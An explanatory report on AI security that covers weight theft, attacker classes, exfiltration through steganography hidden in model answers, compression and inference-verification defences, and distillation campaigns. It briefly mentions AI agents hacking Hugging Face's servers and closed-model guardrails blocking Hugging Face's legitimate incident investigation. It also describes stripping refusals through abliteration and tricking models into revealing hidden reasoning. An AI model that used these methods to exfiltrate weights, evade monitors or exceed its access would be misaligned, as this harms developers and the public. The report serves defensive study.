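# AI security: protecting model weights, AI know-how and chips from theft and misuse

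## What is AI security meant to protect, and from whom?

AI security is the work of keeping advanced AI models, the know-how behind them and the chips that run them away from thieves, spies and buyers legally barred from having them. Developers have always had a commercial reason to do this. Public safety has become a second reason as models have grown more capable, because a model that can help with cyberattacks or the design of a biological weapon endangers the public if malicious people obtain it. The neighbouring field of AI safety addresses a different problem, which is making models behave as intended.

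### Weights, training and inference

Much of AI security is about protecting the computer files that store a model's weights. The leading AI models are neural networks, programs made of layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, and together they determine what the model produces for any input.

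Developers set a model's weights by training it, rather than choosing them by hand. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide, describes the process. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards good answers, partly to make it more useful and partly to make it refuse harmful requests.

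Inference means running a finished model. A user's request goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), the chips combine these with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and the reply comes out one token at a time. Inference does not change the weights, so one weights file can serve any number of requests, and a copy of it works exactly as well as the original.

A copy of a model's weights is valuable because it carries the result of the developer's spending on chips, data and methods, and a thief skips nearly all of that spending. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference cost less than $0.005 per thousand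 tokens by RAND's estimate, or less than seven dollars for a million words of output. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a thief would need more computing power per answer than the 2024 figure implies, but using a model still costs far less than developing one.

### Know-how and chips

Developers and governments try to protect three assets, one of which is model weights. Another is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems and are separate from any one model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category new network designs, ways of cleaning training data, cheap methods of improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running a finished model faster. It cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that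 such advances halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that had learned this method before it was published could have made each of its later models far more usable, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these might still sell the method to someone who has them.

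Insights are also harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes a large unauthorised transfer easier to notice, and most people who use the weights don't need to read the whole file. An insight may fit into a few sentences of conversation, and it can be in code, design documents and the memories of staff at once. Some insights lose their value within weeks because others find them independently, and a developer can't always predict which ones will.

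The third asset is AI chips, along with the technology for designing and making them. AI chips, also called accelerators, include graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units. A chip can't be copied like a file, so the concern is that someone barred from buying chips will obtain them anyway, or will obtain the designs and machinery to make their own. Chips also matter for the other two assets, because a thief needs hardware to use stolen weights or methods.

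### Theft, misuse and sabotage

Theft means taking any of these assets without permission. Thieves also target assets other than weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design, but no weights.

Misuse means using a model for a purpose that its developer or the law forbids, or without any right to use it. People can misuse a model through an ordinary account. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Misuse can also begin with stolen access. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) describes how attackers took an access key from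 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used up credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. The attackers could use a model but did not get a copy of it, which, unlike a key, its owner could not have cancelled.

Sabotage means damaging or secretly altering a model, its training data or the machines it depends on. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) give an example in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned legitimate code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers download models and software. The draft also cites research in which an attack on a GPU's memory altered a model and substantially reduced its accuracy.

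Thiergart thinks sabotage would remain a threat even if Chinese developers caught up with American ones and had little left to steal. Two close rivals would each gain by setting the other back, and damage that builds up slowly could waste a lot of time and computing power before anyone noticed. Her argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will soon do much of AI research, so that a delay of weeks might decide who leads. If that forecast is wrong, sabotage would still be harmful, but its victim could probably recover.

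### Open and closed weights

Anthropic could find the accounts it banned because Claude is a closed-weight model. The weights stay with the developer, and everyone else sends requests to a service the developer oversees. The weights of open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, are published for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home". Open-weight models are often not open source in the usual sense, because many developers keep back the training code and data.

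Published weights fall outside theft protection because nobody needs to steal them. RAND excludes them from its analysis because it sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to many casual users, but nobody can recall copies stored elsewhere. The only decision that matters for secrecy is therefore whether to publish. Tampering is still a concern, since a user may download an altered copy.

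People disagree about that decision. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Hugging Face's experience offers some support for this. It used open-weight models to investigate a break-in after the guardrails on closed models had blocked its work as a suspected attack. The companies also claimed that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

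Good open models also make stolen weights less valuable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, stolen weights give the thief a lead of some months over models anyone can download for free. Whether that lead justifies a large operation to steal them depends on what the newest models can do that last year's could not.

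### What a thief gains, and what is still missing

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so the best guide to what a thief could do is how people already remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because of its post-training, and a little more training can undo that. Another technique, abliteration, removes the model's tendency to refuse any request. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He sells defences for AI systems and may be overstating it, but Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term.

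A thief could also run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access. Studying the weights might reveal some of the methods used to produce them, or expose weaknesses that similar closed models share. The thief could also build on the model, for instance by training it further for a specialised task, without repeating the research that produced it.

A thief needs more than the weights to use a stolen model. Running it takes only a few chips for occasional questions, but a great many to serve a large population of users or run thousands of copies at once. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections into which the weights fit, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves. Engineers have to get the model running and keep it running. Commercial products also include parts that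 a thief wouldn't get by stealing a model's weights. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with web access, content filters and other software. The developer also goes on correcting faults and training successors, while the stolen copy stays the same unless the thief has the staff and computing power to improve it. A well-equipped rival laboratory is therefore likely to get much more out of the same weights than a criminal gang would, although a gang with one harmful use in mind might not need much.

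### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC), meaning the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions as they stood in 2024.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
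| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
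| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access already | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
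| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes describe operations, and one state may carry out operations in several classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each conduct an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only their highest priorities. A developer assessing whether a foreign state could steal its model therefore has to judge how much that state wants it.

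RAND's OC3 class includes both a ten-person gang and a single employee who has almost no budget but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. But the measures overlap only in part, so a company could be well defended against the gang and poorly defended against the employee.

The figures are least reliable for the most capable attackers. A state that has already built its tools pays only to use them again, so counting the full cost of an attack can make it look less feasible than it is. Many state operations also never become public, and the experts RAND consulted agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower classes.

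The scale also measures effort in people and working time, and AI may be making that measure less accurate. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and speeds up the development of new attacks. They count AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as possible insiders. CBS News mentions a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers. An amateur with a capable model may get much further in a few days than the 2024 definitions allow for.

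### Inside an AI data centre

Developers keep weights mainly in data centres, buildings full of AI chips for training and inference. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, a practice she expected to decline. Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre's computing environment into four zones.

The data storage zone holds training data and models on several tiers of storage that trade speed against cost. The computing zone contains the accelerators, with very fast memory packaged beside them and networks that let thousands of chips work as one machine. The servers must load the weights from storage into that memory to answer requests, so a model in service exists in more than one place. The access zone connects the centre to the outside world. It checks who is making each request, and a gateway passes requests to the right servers and can log both requests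 and answers. Data also enter and leave through this zone, and some high-security centres limit how fast data can move in and out.

Administrators work from the management zone, where they configure the machines, schedule jobs and watch for intrusions. This zone connects to a small controller on each server. The controller runs independently of the main operating system and can change the server's lowest-level software, so an intruder who took control of one could bypass many of the usual defences.

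NIST published this scheme as a draft for comment in July 2026. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which Guo and Tomlinson assign to a separate effort. The model's owner may not own the data centre. Where several customers share the machines, the users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights kept safe, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from its customers.

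## How could model weights be stolen, and has it happened?

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to reach a machine that holds them, find a way to read them, and move a very large file elsewhere before anyone intervenes. Burglars, spies and criminal hackers have done the first two many times against other targets. Moving the file is more unusual, because weights are far bigger than the passwords, emails and documents that most data thieves take.

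### RAND's 38 routes

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. It included most of them because it found evidence that someone had used them against a real digital system. It added a few newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. The incidents below, from RAND's catalogue, show that each kind of attack has worked before, though none of them was a theft of weights.

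| Category | Number of vectors | What the attacker does | A documented incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to make a machine obey the attacker | Spies used four previously unknown flaws to infect the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains or guesses a real user's password or key | An intruder got into Uber in 2022 with deceptive messages aimed at its staff |
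| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks or forges the mechanism that decides who may enter | Intruders at DigiNotar, which vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates in 2011 and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system, a spare copy or a weaker way in | A thief took a laptop with personal records of 17.5 million US veterans and service members |
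| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits AI software, or learns about a model from its answers | A malicious package got into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and extracted sensitive data |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated machines, or picks up signals and conversations | The security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks |
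| Physical access | 7 | Enters the premises or tampers with equipment, by stealth or force | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank's London office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromises a supplier or its products | Attackers reached the American retailer Target through its air-conditioning contractor and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers |
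| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruits, bribes, threatens or plants an insider | US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023, accusing them of passing military information to China for bribes |

Attackers often combine these methods. The people who broke into LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update. The attackers recorded the employee's keystrokes to steal a password, then used it to reach sensitive company material.

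A developer can't make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. Excellent software security won't help if a researcher forgot to delete a temporary copy of the weights, or if files left over from training sit on an unguarded server. RAND's experts also agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A foreign agency can hide its identity when it approaches an employee and invent a cause to suit the person. Somebody who would never spy for a rival state might still help what looks like a campaign for more openness, or for slower AI development.

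Two of the AI-specific methods use a model's answers. Distillation trains a second model on them and needs no access to the weights. Model extraction works out the weights themselves from the answers. Researchers have used it to recover one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. The experts' opinions on recovering a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

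### Which attackers can use which route

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, senior staff at AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It asked them to score the feasibility of each attack method from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of attacker. Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. RAND asked the experts to correct its draft scores and held workshops where they could debate them in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores roughly represent the middle of their opinions. RAND also rejected any claim contradicted by known incidents.

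Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers, criminal groups and insiders (OC1 to OC3), but higher for state operations (OC4 or OC5). A company that prepared only for criminals could overlook all eight.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a well-funded criminal can buy one, but states can collect them in bulk. China, for example, requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the software's maker. Monitoring software and a second layer of defence may stop an intruder who has two zero-days, but an intruder with fifty can probably defeat the monitoring software as well.

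The scores are more reliable for ordinary hacking, where the experts mostly agreed, than for methods involving physical break-ins, suppliers or human agents, where they disagreed widely. On AI-specific attacks, they agreed mainly that the uncertainty was large. Each score is also for a single attempt on a weakly defended company. A well-defended developer should be harder to steal from, but a persistent attacker can try again. A method with a 2% chance of working on each attempt would have an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

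### A large file and a narrow channel

An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out. If they leave over a network, the time this takes is

T = 8Nb / (kr)

where T is the copying time in seconds, N is the number of parameters (another word for the weights, for this purpose) and b is the number of bytes that store each one. The 8 converts bytes to bits. The thief can shrink the file by a compression factor k, and r is the rate at which data leaks out, in bits per second.

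A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 4.4 hours, which is short enough to finish overnight. At one megabit per second, copying it would take about 185 days, or about 12 days if the thief first compressed it 16-fold.

The defender has most control over r. A cap on outgoing data is useful because it still helps if an intruder is already inside, and it slows down every way of sending the file over the network, including ways nobody has thought of yet. The cap has to cover the whole site, since a thief could split the file among many servers. It doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, and it doesn't protect small secrets, such as a key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

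RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm the service. RAND included hardware-enforced limits in its benchmark for SL4, the level meant to stop most state operations.

A cap on outgoing data is hard to set for a popular service because its customers need so much data. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (LLM means large language model), Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) modelled a theft from a service similar to OpenAI's GPT-4. They assumed 100 million daily users and a 1.8-trillion-parameter model that takes up 3.6 terabytes. If each user received ten pages of text a day, the service would send out about three terabytes daily. A cap at that level would let out nearly a whole model's worth of data every day, so the defender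 also has to stop an intruder from using much of that allowance.

### How compression shortens a theft

Brown and colleagues model an intruder who has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot physically connect a drive to the server. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and blocks anything in an unexpected format, so the intruder hides the data inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography, and collects it through fake customer accounts. The researchers assume that the intruder can run at most 200,000 accounts without arousing suspicion, hide data in at most a tenth of what those accounts receive, and compress the weights 32-fold.

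With those limits, the fastest possible thefts work out as follows.

| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The same text and one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | About 7 minutes |

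Compression cuts the time a theft takes from years to months, or from months to days. Adding one image a day to the text speeds up the theft even more, by about 50-fold, because an image file contains much more data than ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model's weights on servers that send out only text, and producing images and speech on separate machines.

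A shorter theft also gives the defender fewer chances to notice it. The study assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, the text-only theft would succeed about 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% with it. But the daily figure is a guess, and the study assumed it stays the same no matter how much data the intruder sends. A real defender would probably be more likely to notice a large leak than a small one.

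Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but a thief can compress them further, because developers need the compressed version to work immediately and a thief can repair a damaged copy later. The researchers replaced groups of weights with approximations from a small shared list, then retrained the rebuilt model to recover what it had lost. They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, cutting storage from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retraining on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train it originally. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The researchers describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

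The results were weaker on a larger model, Qwen2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as many tokens. They suggested that 160-fold compression might be possible for Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, but they had measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model could still answer questions. The 32-fold figure in the theft model is also slightly beyond anything they tested on Qwen2-1.5B, which had already lost eight points at 0.58 bits per weight. Compression of around 14-fold is therefore well supported for one small model, but its effect on the largest models is still an extrapolation.

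The study also tested three defences. The first retrained a model so that its weights had fewer patterns for compression to exploit. This made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

The second defence, which Buck Shlegeris had proposed in 2023, changed the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. Shlegeris had also described how an attacker could get round it by converting the pieces to a common form. The researchers tried this and easily recovered a usable layer of a model, but recovering all the layers at once proved much harder.

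The third defence hid a watermark in the weights that recorded when and where that copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip. The researchers could still read it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens, though that is far fewer than the billion that repaired the compressed model. Brown and colleagues consider this the most promising of the three defences because it takes little compute and could show an owner where a stolen model came from. However, it doesn't stop the theft, and the researchers did not test it against a thief who was trying to remove it or against their own compression method.

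### Checking answers for hidden data

A defender can also try to reduce how much of each answer an intruder can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the service's requests and answers and having a separate, trusted server check a random sample.

The check works because a model's answers can be reproduced almost exactly. For each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible choice, and the server picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, request and seed should therefore make nearly all the same choices. Small rounding differences leave more than one choice possible at only about 2% of positions. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and many of the new tokens will be ones that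 the checking server would almost never choose. Checking is also more efficient than generating the answer, because the second server can process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

This gives the researchers a limit on how much data the intruder can hide, whatever method the intruder uses. The intruder can hide nothing at a position where the checking server would accept only one token, and one bit where it would accept two.

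The team tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold, so in the study's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then newer models might have made it worth much less.

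The intruder could recover much of that time by compressing the weights, which Rinberg and colleagues treat as impossible to compress. If they could shrink the weights 16-fold without ruining the model, the 200 days would become about 12 or 13. The defence would still help, but a security team would have to act within days.

The false-positive rate is also unclear, because the study gives it as 0.01 (1%) in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, the first figure would mean about five false alarms in every 500-token answer, and the second about one in every 20 such answers, which a security team could handle far more easily.

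The method also assumes that the intruder doesn't control the checking server, since someone who controlled both it and the main server could defeat the scheme. The logs must be safe from tampering, and the intruder must be unable to predict which answers will be checked. The intruder must also have no other way to get the weights out, such as a stolen disk, a developer's laptop or a signal hidden in the timing of messages. The tests covered only text generated in the standard way, although many services now use a faster method called speculative decoding. An intruder might also find prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary prompts do.

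A correct alarm doesn't stop a theft by itself. To stop it, the operator could hold back answers until they pass the check, or slow down accounts and chips that produce too many suspicious tokens. Otherwise, data keeps leaving while someone investigates.

### The public record

Model weights have leaked, although the second International AI Safety Report identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports that a Meta language model appeared online in March 2023 and that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. These cases don't necessarily contradict the Safety Report, because a leak can begin with someone who was entitled to have a copy.

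The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The most capable intruders typically stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them. An earlier RAND study found that the developer of a zero-day typically had it for five years before an outsider discovered the same flaw. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read its customers' messages. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that did discover a theft might also keep quiet to protect its reputation.

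Anyone who published stolen weights or sold them widely would probably attract attention, as the people behind the two leaks did. The lack of public reports therefore gives some reason to doubt that criminals or activists have stolen a leading model and released it. It gives much less reason to doubt that a state has stolen one and runs it privately, because that theft would not be visible from outside.

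Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to five companies about the matter on 30 September 2026. A company's denial would add little to what is known unless the company also explained how it would detect a theft and how far back its logs go.

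## How can AI capabilities be copied without stealing the weights?

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without stealing its weights. It can train its own model on the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. It can also learn how the developer built the model, often from an employee. Defences against weight theft help much less here, because the information gets out through customers and staff who are allowed to see it.

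### How distillation works

Developers call the model being trained the "student" and the stronger one the "teacher". The student's developer usually starts with a pre-trained model. The developer sends the teacher many prompts on the skills the student should learn, such as programming or mathematics, throws out the bad replies, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

The training works token by token. At each point in a saved reply, the student calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the developer checks how much probability it gave to the token the teacher actually used. For a reply of n tokens, the total error is

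L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token, and so on. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the error, while one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total. After enough examples, the student tends to give similar answers to new prompts of the same kind.

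A student can learn more if it is trained on the steps the teacher writes on its way to an answer, as well as on the answer itself. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these steps can contain information the answer leaves out. For example, the steps in a solution to a hard mathematics problem can teach the student how to break such problems up. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the full steps from customers for this reason, and distillers try to trick the models into revealing them.

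The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it can have a different size and architecture. It learns only from the prompts somebody sent, so it may do well on the chosen tasks and worse on others. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House warning by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones. Those models may match on popular tests but not on every task.

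The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Its developer can add new ones, but the process doesn't require it. OpenAI warns that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills useful for cyberattacks. If so, a provider can't prevent the transfer of dangerous abilities just by refusing dangerous requests.

### The September 2026 warning

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies write that the companies have together extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

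The table summarises the accusations. The details for Z.AI come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent functions, for its R1 and V3 models |
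| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Versions of the same four | Software engineering and mathematics, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering, for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agent functions, for its Step 4 model |
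| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The DeepSeek entry can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, which OpenAI had already accused in January 2025, but it is a reason to treat the other dates and model lists with some caution.

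The agencies also claim, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. This is harder to establish than the copying itself. Billions of tokens is little compared with the trillions used in pre-training, although a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect in post-training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact. It points out that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and that learning to use them well is itself a research problem.

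Anthropic has argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that this progress therefore doesn't prove that limits on chip exports have failed. Anthropic supports those limits and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do this.

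The Chinese government rejected the accusations. *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, a CNN report published by WHDH, quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington as calling the American complaints a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited that development to China's self-reliance and scientific strength. The commerce ministry claimed that the US had itself "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment, but its report includes no reply from either.

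### How a campaign differs from ordinary use

Anthropic and other American developers don't offer their models in China, so the accused companies have to get access indirectly. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests on and hide where they came from. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another.

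Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer might reach in a few weeks. Many of the accounts may therefore have looked normal individually, so the provider has to detect coordination between them.

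Help Net Security lists the signs that the agencies recommend looking for. A campaign may send requests day and night without the pauses a human user would take, or a new subscription may hit its usage limit almost immediately. Groups of accounts may act in coordination, and their identifying details may suddenly change. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. A company's automated software can run all night, and a new business customer may have a large backlog of work. A provider can be more confident that it has found a campaign when several signs appear together, particularly if other providers have seen the same network addresses.

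### Defences and what they cost honest customers

The agencies want providers to check customers' identities more carefully. Stricter checks make creating thousands of accounts more expensive, but they also mean more paperwork and less privacy for everyone else. They do little to stop someone who passes the check and then resells access.

Providers can also make the answers less useful for training, mainly by hiding the reasoning steps. OpenAI tested how often automated attackers that adapted as they went could recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. OpenAI ran the test itself. The model changed as well as the safeguards, so the improvement may not be due to the safeguards alone. The test also doesn't cover ordinary distillation from the answers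 that every customer can see. Hiding the reasoning also stops honest customers from inspecting it in full to find out where an answer went wrong.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports a similar improvement, estimating that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic can only measure the harvesting it knows about, so the estimate might miss a campaign that had found a way around the new methods.

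The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its false-positive rate was below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, a service that receives ten million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them.

A false alarm matters more when the provider responds in secret. The agencies suggest that providers quietly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, for instance by limiting the depth of reasoning or making the style inconsistent. Providers could also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then pay for one model and get another, and wouldn't know to complain because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Secret changes could also spoil the results of safety tests, so the agencies advise providers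 to tell researchers and outside evaluators about them.

Adding random noise to the answers can make them less accurate for all users. Some researchers have tried altering only a few sentences on which the rest of a reasoning trace depends, hoping to make the trace less useful as training data while leaving most of it readable. Distillers can counter this too. The agencies say the Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to find out whether a provider has tampered with them.

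None of these defences works well against someone who buys logs of other people's conversations with a model, because the buyer never contacts the provider's service and the provider sees only ordinary customers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign developers buying such logs from conversations held through legitimate accounts.

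Distillation is also cheap enough that making it several times more expensive may not stop it. Generating a billion tokens would cost under $5,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of inference costs. Customers pay more than that, and newer models may cost more to run, but the total is still far below the cost of developing a leading model. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, and that governments might need broader policies.

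### Theft, breach of contract or normal research?

The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Nobody involved objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

Breach of contract is the easiest accusation to support. Anthropic says the three companies it named violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. If they used false accounts to do so, that is a breach whether or not distillation itself is legitimate. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a company that bought the data from someone else may not be bound, and an American developer may struggle to enforce a judgment in China.

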